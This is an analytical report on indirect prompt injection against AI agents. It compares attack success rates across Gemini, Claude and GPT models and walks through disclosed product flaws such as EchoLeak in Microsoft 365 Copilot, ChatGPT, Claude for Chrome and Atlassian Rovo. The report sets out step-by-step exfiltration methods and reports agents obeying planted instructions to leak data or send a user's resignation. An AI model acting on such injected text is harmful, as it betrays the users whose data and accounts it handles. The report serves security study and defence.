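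### Are the more capable Gemini models more secure?

Shi and colleagues concluded that more capable models aren't necessarily more secure. Intuitively, a more capable model should recognise planted instructions more often, but they did not find that greater capability alone brought this protection.

Their account includes results for undefended versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but no figures comparing the same attacks across successive versions of Gemini. Google published such figures two months later in *Gemini 2.5*, for three of the four attacks, all on the email test. Flash-Lite is the smallest and least capable type of model in the table, Flash is in the middle and Pro is the most capable. Google gave the rates for Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 and the change since Gemini 1.5, so the rates for Gemini 1.5 can be calculated.

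| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.0 Flash-Lite | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 98.2% | 52.0% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 99.4% | 75.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 87.8% | 64.8% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 30.8% |
| Most successful of the three | 96.2% | 99.4% | 75.4% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 63.8% |

Only the Gemini 2.5 models had the adversarial training. The 98.4% for TAP on Gemini 2.0 Flash is slightly below the 99.8% that Shi and colleagues give for Gemini 2.0, but the difference is too small to matter here.

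Within each Gemini version, the more capable model was more vulnerable to the attack that worked best against it. The difference was small for Gemini 1.5, where nearly all attacks succeeded, and large for Gemini 2.0, where the most effective attack succeeded 75.4% of the time on Flash-Lite and 98.4% on Flash. The more capable model did worse in seven of the nine comparisons of individual attacks. The exceptions were Beam Search on the Gemini 2.0 models and TAP on the Gemini 2.5 models.

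Gemini 2.0 Flash, the newer and more capable model, resisted Actor Critic and Beam Search better than Gemini 1.5 Flash did, but TAP's success rate rose by 16 percentage points. Google attributes this increase to improved capabilities, which it says also gave attackers more to exploit in natural-language attacks like TAP. This could mean that the target model was better at following an elaborate scenario, or that a better model was writing the attacks. The published figures don't separate these possibilities.

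Google attributes Flash-Lite's lower rates under Actor Critic and TAP to its lower capability rather than greater resistance. Like the weak models in AgentDojo, it may have tried to obey some injections but made a mistake, such as copying the passport number incorrectly. Testers would have to record how often the model attempted the leak to distinguish such failures from resistance, and the table does not show this.

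Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted all three attacks better than Gemini 2.0 Flash, despite being more capable. Google credits the adversarial training. Google also reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro is less resilient than Gemini 2.5 Flash, and takes this as a sign that greater capability still limits how effective its defences can be.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than the wording suggests. Google did not publish results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro without the adversarial training, so the pattern in the table could mean that Pro was more vulnerable than Flash to begin with, that the training had less effect on Pro, or that the two models received different amounts of it.

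TAP's results don't fit Google's summary. The attack succeeded 53.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 30.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the more capable model resisted it better. TAP is also the only one of the three attacks that an outsider could run without the model's probabilities.

Chance could account for part of these differences. With 500 conversations, a measured rate near 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points, which is small compared with most of the gaps. But that margin covers only the choice of conversations. Each search also involves luck, most obviously in Beam Search, which depends on finding useful random tokens. Google reports one success rate for each attack on each model, so readers can't tell how much a second search would have changed it. The gap between 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 63.8% on Gemini 2.5 Pro may partly reflect a search that went badly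 on one model and well on the other.

The figures support the claim that capability does not guarantee security. Gemini 2.0 Flash was more capable than its predecessor and more vulnerable to the attack that worked best on it. But the figures don't establish that capability itself makes a model easier to hijack, because they cover only six models, which differ in many other ways.

Progress in refusing harmful requests did not carry over to injections either. In the same technical report, Google describes separate automated tests that tried to make the models produce dangerous content. The violation rate fell from 38.3% on Gemini 1.5 Flash to 25.2% on Gemini 2.0 Flash, but TAP succeeded more often at stealing passport numbers from the newer model. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest violation rate of the five models tested, at 24.3%, yet two of the three injection attacks worked on it more than 60%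 of the time.

Outside specialists also tested an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro for indirect injection before its general release. They looked for weaknesses in its function calls and for subject areas where it was easier to hijack. Google mentions this work in *Gemini 2.5* but gives no success rates.

### Later Gemini models

Google has since moved on to Gemini 3 and Gemini 4. In a later account of its defences for Workspace, its office software suite, Google describes indirect injection as a problem that nobody can solve permanently. The adversarial robustness section of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers jailbreaks for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological harm. The earlier Gemini results showed that a model can improve on that kind of test while remaining vulnerable to injections.

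Outside tests give some idea of how later Gemini models respond to injections. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026), indirect attacks succeeded 60.0% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, 40.4% on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and 35.9% on GPT-5.4. An automated agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 developed the injections by practising on GPT-5.1. They worked better on Gemini than on the newer GPT models, although one would expect them to work best on models closely related to GPT-5.1.

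The attack on Gemini 3 Pro was not fully adaptive, because the attacking agent had adjusted its injections to another company's model. A search aimed at Gemini might have found stronger injections. The 60.0% isn't directly comparable to the 30.8% to 63.8% that Google measured on Gemini 2.5 Pro, because the tasks, tools and attacks were different. But it does show that injections remained a serious weakness in a model released after the adversarially trained Gemini 2.5.

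The attacking agent also used approaches that DeepMind's email and calendar tests did not cover. Without human guidance, it settled on injections that imitate official documents, such as company policies, technical documentation and internal memos. It placed some of them in the tools' descriptions, which a model can normally trust. Training a model to distrust instructions in a stranger's email may not help much against text like this, judging by the poor results in the calendar tests.

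The public evidence on injections is more favourable for Gemini 4, but it comes from PromptArmor, a security vendor with a commercial interest. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark is the only known one in which any attack has succeeded on Gemini 4 Carbon, a model from October 2026. If that is right, the model has withstood every other known benchmark. However, benchmarks often reuse attacks prepared in advance, and Gemini 2.5 also looked far safer against such attacks than it did when DeepMind's software could keep searching for new ones.

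## Have deployed products leaked data this way?

Security researchers have made Microsoft 365 Copilot, ChatGPT and other widely used products send private or invented data to servers the researchers controlled. In 2026, security companies described criminal campaigns that mostly targeted payments, but they named no victim whose agent had leaked private data.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

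Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions about their work. It searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal websites and Teams chats, and puts relevant passages into the context of a language model, which in early 2025 was OpenAI's GPT-4. Only employees can question Copilot, but outsiders can add text to a mailbox it searches by emailing the employee. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of Aim Security, found that one email from outside could make Copilot send out other information in its context. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the finders' own account of the attack, called EchoLeak, which had to get past several protections.

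1. Copilot had to retrieve the attacker's email while answering a question that the attacker couldn't choose. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on many common office topics and repeated the instructions in each one.
2. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injections before they reached the model. The email addressed its instructions to the human recipient and never mentioned AI, and the classifier let it through.
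3. The model followed the instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and wrote it into a web address in its answer. Copilot normally removed outside links from answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them.
4. A user would have had to click an ordinary link. The researchers made the address that of an image, which the user's browser tried to load by itself.
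5. The browser accepted images only from a list of approved sites. One of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any other address on request, so it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also told Copilot not to mention it, so the user would have seen a normal answer, perhaps with what looked like a broken image. The data at risk included the chat history and any files or messages that Copilot had retrieved. According to Ravia, a company's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

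Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and disclosed it on June 11 as CVE-2025-32711, its number in a public catalogue of software flaws. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reported that customers did not have to do anything. The catalogue entry, reproduced by GCVE (2025), lists severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database. Both organizations rated the loss of confidentiality as high. Microsoft's score is higher mainly because the company assumed that the damage extends beyond the flawed component.

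Nobody is known to have been harmed. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed this, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed exploitation as "none" on June 14, 2025. Reddy and Gujral (2025) reach the same conclusion in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study. They take the technical details from Aim Labs, so the main independent support for the finding is Microsoft's acknowledgement of the flaw.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing a concrete data leak in a production system. In a blog post about the disclosure, Willison describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in "a dozen different products". Ravia makes the narrower claim that earlier attacks required the user to point the chatbot at a malicious source, or could extract only very restricted data.

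Microsoft has since disclosed other information leaks in Copilot, including *CVE-2026-42824* and *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. Microsoft described the first in nearly the same words as EchoLeak and said it had already been fully fixed.

### ChatGPT and a birthday

EchoLeak depended on gaps in Copilot's link and image filters. In a study published in May 2026, Yang and colleagues instead used ChatGPT's ordinary ability to open web pages. Their attacker controls a page that the user asks ChatGPT to summarise. The page's styling hides some of the text from the user but not from ChatGPT.

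The first tests measured how often an injection could hijack ChatGPT 5.3, without trying to steal anything. An older technique, which presents the user's task as already finished, worked in 4 of 136 attempts (3%). The new technique makes the user's request look like a worked example and the attacker's request look like the next task. It worked in 121 of 168 attempts (72%).

They tested a complete leak separately, on ChatGPT 5.2. Chatbots often refuse a direct instruction to put personal information into a web address, so the hidden text sent ChatGPT to a second page containing a jailbreak. Jailbreaks usually come from the user, but this one came from a stranger's page. ChatGPT then opened an address that contained the fictitious user's birthday, which the researchers assumed was stored in the chatbot's memory. The server logged the three page requests within five seconds.

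The 72% is not a leak rate, because a leak also requires the jailbreak to work, and Yang and colleagues did not measure how often it did. If the jailbreak had worked half the time, independently of the step they measured, the whole attack would have succeeded in about 36% of attempts. They ran all the tests in Korean, with a user request that the attacker had correctly guessed. They noticed that small changes in tone affected the results. The personal data was invented, so nobody was harmed. They report no response from OpenAI.

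### Claude for Chrome

Claude for Chrome is an Anthropic browser extension that lets Claude act in a browser where the user is already signed in to email and other accounts. In late April 2026, the security company LayerX showed that another extension, even one with no special permissions, could take control of the assistant. Anthropic responded in May by limiting outside requests to nine fixed tasks, three of which read the user's Gmail, latest Google Doc or calendar.

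Another company, Manifold Security, then found that a rogue extension could still start these tasks. A click on a particular button on Claude's website starts a task in Claude for Chrome, which doesn't check that a person made the click. The attack works only if the user has installed an extension that can run code on that website. By default, the user must still approve the task, but in a mode called "Act without asking" the task runs immediately.

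The Hacker News (2026) unpacked the version of the extension that Anthropic had released on July 7 and confirmed that the flaw was still there. Manifold had reported it to Anthropic on May 21. Anthropic acknowledged the report the next day but closed it, saying that LayerX's earlier report already covered the underlying problem. By July 14 Anthropic had published neither a fix nor a response to Manifold's findings. The Hacker News reports no victims.

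This case is weaker evidence of a data leak than EchoLeak. The rogue extension can choose a task but can't change its wording, and The Hacker News describes no step in which the data reaches the attacker. According to TechRadar, one task has Claude find promotional emails and click their unsubscribe links. Manifold classifies the attack as indirect prompt injection, but the attacker plants no text. The extension fakes a click to choose the task, and Claude receives an instruction that Anthropic wrote.

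The finding was one of four attacks on AI agents that different teams published within about ten days that July (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

### Atlassian Rovo and Grok

Atlassian makes Jira, which companies use to track work, and Confluence, where they keep internal documents. Its AI agent, Rovo, can search both. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, published in August 2026, describes an attack in which a user uploads a guide found online, which contains an injection, and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo collects tickets and documents, adds their contents to the attacker's web address and opens it without asking for approval. The attacker then reads the data in the website's log.

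The attack worked even when the company had turned off web search for all its employees. That setting stopped Rovo from searching the web but not from opening a URL. A user who reopened the chat later would see the suggested ticket updates but no trace of the leak.

PromptArmor says that it reported the flaw to Atlassian on May 23 and received a case number, but heard nothing more in over two months and published its findings while Rovo was still vulnerable. The only account of the flaw comes from PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks. The company reports no real victims.

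The evidence about Grok, xAI's chatbot, also comes only from the company that found the flaw. According to Adversa AI's *Grok chat history leak* (2026), asking Grok to summarise a malicious web page could expose the user's chat history to an attacker. Adversa AI reported the flaw to xAI in June and could still reproduce it on August 19.

### Four ways for data to leave

These products and the earlier test agents leaked data through different exit channels.

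| Exit channel | How the data leaves | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit tool call | The application runs a sending tool that the model has called | Emails from the banking agent tested by Alizadeh and colleagues |
| Automatically loaded image or link | The user's browser requests an address in the model's answer | EchoLeak |
| Web request | The agent opens an address containing the data | Rovo, ChatGPT |
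| Write to a shared document | The agent saves the data where the attacker can read it | The calendar event in Google DeepMind's tests |

A browser loads the images on a page automatically. To request an image, it sends the full address, including any private data the model has written into it, to the server that supposedly holds the image. The server receives the data even if it returns no image, and this happens before the user has read the answer. Marketing companies have long used the same behaviour to learn when someone opens an email.

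A web request by the agent doesn't need a click either, because opening pages is part of its job. Companies often call such attacks "zero-click", meaning that no further click is needed to release the data. The user may still have to act first. Rovo's user uploaded the malicious file, and Copilot's user had to ask a question.

A product can more easily ask for the user's approval before an explicit tool call, such as sending an email, because the call is clearly marked as sending something and the recipient is visible. Opening a web page looks like reading, so a product may allow it without asking.

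Writing to a shared document can look just as routine. Azure DevOps, a Microsoft service for managing software projects, gives coding agents tools to read proposed code changes, update work items and run automated jobs. In July 2026 Manifold Security showed that invisible text in the description of a proposed change could make a developer's agent steal data when the developer asked for a review (*Microsoft Built the Guardrail. It Just Forgot One Door*, 2026). The agent uses the developer's permissions, as Underhill (2026) points out in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, so it may be able to read projects that the attacker cannot. It could then leak their contents without contacting an outside server, by copying them into a work item that the attacker can see.

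### Criminal use in 2026

The people behind all these demonstrations were researchers. Evidence of criminal use is thinner and mostly concerns other goals.

*Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) covers two real campaigns that the security company Zscaler described in July 2026. The attackers pushed their websites up the search rankings so that agents would find them, but they did not ask the agents for private data in either campaign. In one, they disguised a site as software documentation and told coding agents to fix an error by buying a $3 licence key, payable to the attackers in cryptocurrency. In the other, they imitated the site of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and told agents to treat the copy as genuine.

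The phishing emails that Barracuda reported in October were meant to deceive people through their AI assistants. They came with a password-protected attachment that led to malware or the theft of login details. If the recipient overlooked the email, hidden text could make an assistant describe it as legitimate or urgent when summarizing the inbox. The recipient would still have to open the message. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was, according to Mascellino.

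Barracuda listed other examples from outside the laboratory. An invoice contained hidden instructions for an assistant to add a false request to change a supplier's payment details. The example closest to data theft was a web page of technical documentation that could lead a coding assistant to add a line to a login system. That line would send passwords or keys to the attacker when someone later ran the code.

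Criminals may be preparing more such attacks. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools to inject instructions into AI agents.

### Why the cases give no leak rate

One successful attack proves that a leak is possible. Aim Labs first found a version of EchoLeak that needed a click, then one that required the victim to accept an invitation to a website, and kept working until it found a version that needed neither. Researchers who find no leak in a product are less likely to publish, so a list of published leaks is weak evidence of how many products would resist the same effort.

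The accounts of these cases are not enough to estimate the risk to users, because they don't include how many people's agents read an injection or how many of those agents then leaked data. Even for a single product, the people who found the flaws rarely say how many of their attempts failed.

The lack of known victims doesn't show that the rate is low, either, because a victim of EchoLeak or the Rovo attack might never have noticed. A vendor can search its own records for signs of an attack, as Microsoft may have done before it said no customers were affected, but outsiders can't check the result.

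### Would a stronger model have prevented them?

EchoLeak and the Rovo leak both required the model to follow the injected instructions. If the model had ignored them, the data would have stayed safe despite the faults in the surrounding software. Ignoring EchoLeak's instructions would not have been easy, because they read like a request from one person to another. General ability may even have helped the attacker. Ravia argues that GPT-4's skill at complex tasks also made it very good at following complicated malicious instructions.

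A better model would have made little difference with Claude for Chrome, because it would have received a legitimate instruction from its own developer's software, with nothing in the text to show that the click was fake. Manifold reproduced the flaw with Claude Opus, Sonnet and Fable. The extension itself needs to reject clicks that no person made.

Zscaler's tests of the two criminal websites fall somewhere in between. It ran its own agent with 26 different models, and four of them, including versions of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemini, paid for the worthless licence key, so the choice of model clearly mattered in that test. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the imitation DeBank site to be legitimate when they had no trusted reference for the real one. When Zscaler supplied the genuine site for comparison, the fake fooled none of the models.

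## How resistant do developers report their current models to be?

Published leaks don't show how often attacks work, but developers can attack their own models thousands of times before a release. Some publish the success rates in a system card, a document that describes a new model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out in July, reports that attackers succeeded in fewer than 5% of attempts in each test of that model. But when attackers had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, they succeeded at least once in 13 of them.

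### What the figures depend on

Anthropic tests several types of agent separately. A coding agent reads files and runs commands, and a browser agent reads web pages and acts on them. A computer-use agent views screenshots and controls the mouse and keyboard, so it can operate almost any program. A model can resist attacks well as one type of agent and badly as another. When Anthropic released Mythos 5, it reported the lowest attack success rate yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. But in the browser test in the Opus 5 card, 29.7% of attack attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards.

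Safeguards are separate software around the model. Anthropic uses probes, which inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. Some of its products also have a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. Results with safeguards are closer to what a user of the product would experience than results for the model alone.

Many models can also write out their reasoning before they act, which Anthropic calls extended thinking. This doesn't reliably make them more resistant to attacks. When Claude Opus 4.8 used extended thinking, attacks succeeded less often in coding (7.0% of attempts, compared with 17.4% without it) but more often in the browser (31.5%, compared with 17.8%).

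For most of these tests, Anthropic gives both the share of all attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

VentureBeat compared developers' documents in February 2026 and found that only Anthropic had given attack success rates by type of agent, over repeated attempts, and with and without safeguards. OpenAI had published benchmark scores for GPT-5.2 without these breakdowns, and Google had reported only how much Gemini 3 improved on earlier models.

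### One attempt or a hundred

Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, succeeded much more often when the attacker had more attempts. Gray Swan tested the model using attacks from a public competition, selecting ones that had worked on several models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that an attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Rates for rival models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, went as high as 92%.

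These figures may cover more than indirect injection. Anthropic published one chart for indirect injection alone and another that also included jailbreaks and instructions typed directly to the model. Success rates were higher in the second chart. The Decoder doesn't specify which chart it used.

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − 0.953ᵏ. For many attempts, this formula gives much higher rates than Gray Swan measured.

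| Attempts | Expected if all tries were independent and equally likely to work | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% |

As in CAISI's test of repeated attacks, the likely explanation is that attacks succeed easily in some cases and almost never in others. Suppose that attacks never succeed in 37% of cases, and that each attempt has a 7.5% chance of success in the other 63%. A single attempt would then succeed 4.7% of the time on average. The attacker would succeed in about 34% of cases within ten attempts and 63% within 100, very close to the reported figures. Other mixtures would also fit, so this calculation doesn't establish how many cases are safe.

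Anthropic's computer-use test of Opus 5 provides more direct evidence. The attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios, and about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded. All of the successes came from one scenario. If they had been spread at random, they would have occurred in about nine.

This concentration protects a user in a resistant scenario, even from a persistent attacker. It does much less to stop an attacker who doesn't care whose data they get. Such an attacker can email 100 people once each, and the recipients' agents will be doing different tasks. If each agent independently faced the average risk of 4.7%, the chance of at least one success would again be about 99%.

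### Why Anthropic's results form no single trend

Anthropic has used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, to test several generations of Claude. Shade learns from earlier attempts and draws on ideas from human testers. The table gives the share of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once in 200 attempts against Claude without safeguards. The figures are for extended thinking, though VentureBeat doesn't specify the setting for Opus 4.6 in coding.

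| Model | Coding agent | Computer-use agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.5% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 32.5% | 7.1% |

The tests changed along with the models, so the scores in the table are not enough to show that Claude became far easier to hijack through a graphical interface between late 2025 and February 2026, or that Opus 5 is worse at resisting attacks in coding than Opus 4.5 was. After Opus 4.5 with extended thinking resisted every computer-use attack, Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger ones. The 78.6% for Opus 4.6 could reflect a better attacker, a weaker model or both.

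The same result shows that safeguards can help only a little in a difficult setting. VentureBeat reports that safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.6 from 78.6% to 57.1%. Both percentages are consistent with a test of 14 scenarios, the number in the Opus 5 card, so the safeguards may have changed the outcome in only three. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time.

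Comparisons within one card are more reliable, because Anthropic runs the same test on each model. In the computer-use test, Shade succeeded in seven of the 14 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and in one on Opus 5, which suggests a real improvement. In the coding test, it succeeded in 23 of 40 scenarios on Opus 4.8 and 13 on Opus 5, and the share of successful attempts fell from 7.0% to 0.56%. With probes switched on, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in four coding scenarios.

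The coding result is harder to interpret because Shade had practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the newest ones. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might have done better. Anthropic doesn't name the earlier models, but if Opus 4.8 was one of them, the comparison is also biased in favour of Opus 5.

Small differences between rates can be due to chance. When Anthropic added probes to Mythos 5 in the coding test, the success rate per attempt fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from eight to 11. The probes probably didn't make those extra scenarios less safe, because at such low rates a few lucky attempts can change the scenario count.

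Anthropic's browser tests have changed too, so the difference between the 8.0% attack success rate for Opus 4.5 and the 3.7% for Opus 5 doesn't measure an improvement. For Opus 4.5, Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment and counted successes as a share of the attacks that the model encountered. The 8.0% was for the model alone, and the rate with improved safeguards was 1.4%. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether each attack had worked and sometimes counted failures as successes. The Opus 5 test allowed ten attempts, ensured that the model saw every attack, and used a program to check the result.

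Anthropic also found a possible side effect of training a model to resist injections. An automated tester gave an early version of Opus 4.5 made-up search results about Anthropic closing one of its research teams amid a scandal. The model wrote the user a summary that contradicted them. Researchers found activity inside the model that they associate with ignoring injections, and Anthropic believes that training had taught the model to disregard suspicious tool output. An email agent that did the same could fail to tell the user about a genuine but surprising message, and this failure would not show up in an attack success rate.

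### Claude compared with other companies' models

The Opus 5 card includes a comparison with other developers' models on Indirect Prompt Injection, a newer Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic, other developers, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute helped build it. Anthropic stopped using the older Gray Swan benchmark because recent Claude models did too well on it for it to distinguish between them.

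The new benchmark has 28 scenarios that involve coding, computer use and other tools. The attacker's goals include stealing private data, destroying data, taking over the system and making payments. The testers selected 1,130 attacks that had worked against several models and calculated the chance that an attacker would succeed within a given number of attempts.

| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
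|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

Anthropic ran this comparison on a benchmark it had helped to build, and it sells the models that performed best. However, the set-up may have favoured its competitors, because Anthropic tested Claude without additional safeguards but tested the other models through their public services, which may include some.

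The choice of attacks could also have affected the ranking. The collection contains attacks that people in the competition had developed against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Anthropic warns that that model's result isn't comparable with the others.

The gap between Claude and the GPT models was large even on the first attempt. A single attack succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 3.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for Opus 5. An attacker had a better chance with one attempt on Sol than with 15 on Opus 5. Sol's weaknesses also seem to be concentrated in certain scenarios, because if each attempt independently had a 3.1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within 15 attempts about 38% of the time, nearly twice the measured rate.

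GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the three GPT-5.6 models, was also the hardest of the three to attack. But capability doesn't explain the whole ranking. Opus 5 did slightly better than Mythos 5, although Anthropic considers Mythos 5 more capable overall, and every Claude model in the table did better than every model from the other two companies. A developer's training methods may matter more here than the model's capability.

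The rates combine data theft with the other goals, so they don't measure leaks alone. They also come from a fixed collection of attacks, and Anthropic warns in the same card against relying on such tests.

### OpenAI's automated attacker

OpenAI has described how it looks for new attacks on its own browser agent, which runs inside its web browser, ChatGPT Atlas. In OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025), the attacker is a language model that OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, a method that makes successful behaviour more likely. It works in a loop:

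1. The attacker writes a possible injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns everything the agent did, including its written reasoning.
3. The attacker studies this record, revises the injection and tries again. It can do this several times before it settles on a final version.
4. OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the attacks that still work and continue with the user's task.

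The attacker has an advantage over outsiders because it can see the agent's full reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show them. In its work on Gemini, Google DeepMind gave some of its attack software a similar advantage by letting it see the model's probabilities.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because the most serious attacks take many steps. An agent may have to open several pages and fill in forms before it sends money, and only the final result shows whether the attack worked. OpenAI reports that its attacker found ways to lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps. Some of its strategies had not appeared in human testing or outside reports.

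In one demonstration, the attacker put an email containing injected instructions in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. No private data leaked, but a similar injection could try to make an agent forward confidential messages.

OpenAI responded to the attacks by releasing a newly trained version of the agent to all Atlas users in December 2025, along with stronger safeguards around it. OpenAI gave no success rates for either version, so readers can't tell how many attacks the training stopped. They also can't tell whether the attacker found new weaknesses when it searched again, as DeepMind's software did after Gemini's adversarial training.

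OpenAI expects the attacker to improve as the language models behind it improve. This would make it more useful for testing, but criminals can also use better models to write injections.

OpenAI compares prompt injection to scams aimed at people and doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem. It aims to make attacks harder and more expensive. It also advises users to give the agent specific instructions instead of asking it to read their email and do whatever is needed. Ma and colleagues' results with to-do lists support this advice.

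### Results for the newest models

Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, gives injection robustness scores for two newer OpenAI models, 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna. The scores come from a blog's analysis of OpenAI's October 2026 card for the models. If they are the shares of attacks that failed, attacks succeeded 2.87% of the time on Sol and 4.20% on Luna. Cross doesn't give the number of attempts, so the scores can't be compared with the 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts.

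The average also does not show which kinds of attack succeeded. Sol scored 99.99% on a test of whether it followed its standing instructions when other text contradicted them. Cross treats this as a test of direct attacks and considers the lower score on indirect attacks the one that matters for agents that read outside content.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 for prompt injection before releasing them in September. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of their system card, describes resistance to indirect injection as improved. Anthropic released the next versions on November 9 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their system card also has a section on prompt injection, which Mowshowitz (2026) covers in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card.

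PromptArmor's FrontierBreach benchmark is an outside comparison of several recent models. PromptArmor plants attacks in long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, using methods its own researchers have found. The attacks' goals include data theft, ransomware and unauthorised system changes. Each model runs at medium computing effort, and PromptArmor reports how often attacks succeed within five attempts, with 95% confidence intervals.

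| Model | Success within five attempts | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2.4% | ±2.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

GPT-6.2 Astra is not among the 22 models that PromptArmor lists. The margins of error are too wide to rank neighbouring models near the top, but Gemini 4 Carbon did better than Opus 5 by more than chance would easily explain.

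Opus 5 did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in both this comparison and Anthropic's, which supports Anthropic's claim that Opus 5 is more resistant. But its advantage was about threefold here, compared with tenfold in Anthropic's test. Attackers also succeeded against Opus 5 five times as often here, with only a third as many attempts.

Different tasks may account for part of this increase, and PromptArmor has a commercial reason to look for attacks that work. Even so, the result shows that a 2.0% rate on one collection of attacks does not rule out a higher rate on another.

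### Has Opus 5 solved browser injection?

According to the Opus 5 card, Anthropic tested the model in 129 browser environments containing attacks from professional testers and allowed ten attempts in each. None of the attacks succeeded with the company's strongest safeguards switched on. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presented this result as a possible solution to the biggest security flaw in AI agents.

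The Decoder also explained that the zero depends on auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both. Anthropic's results with and without auto mode show how much protection these safeguards add.

| Model, with extended thinking | Scenarios with a success, no safeguards | Scenarios with a success, auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
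| Claude Opus 5 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |

Mythos 5 also reached zero, but attackers hijacked it in more than half of the scenarios when it had no safeguards, so the zero is mainly due to auto mode. Without safeguards, Opus 5 was much more resistant than Opus 4.8 but slightly less resistant than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 is less capable than Mythos 5 but was far more resistant in this test.

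Neither column applies to people who use Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, with auto mode off. Cowork always runs the probes, but Anthropic removed them for the tests without safeguards. Anthropic's browser results also don't include how often auto mode blocks actions the user wanted.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, replied that preventing prompt injection is impossible in general, although developers are getting much better at blocking specific cases. One reader objected in the comments that the paper behind the impossibility claim was about jailbreaks, and that a different kind of model might be able to keep instructions and data apart. The objection has some force, because the difficulty of securing today's models doesn't prove that every possible model would have the same weakness, but Opus 5 is not a new kind of model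 in this respect.

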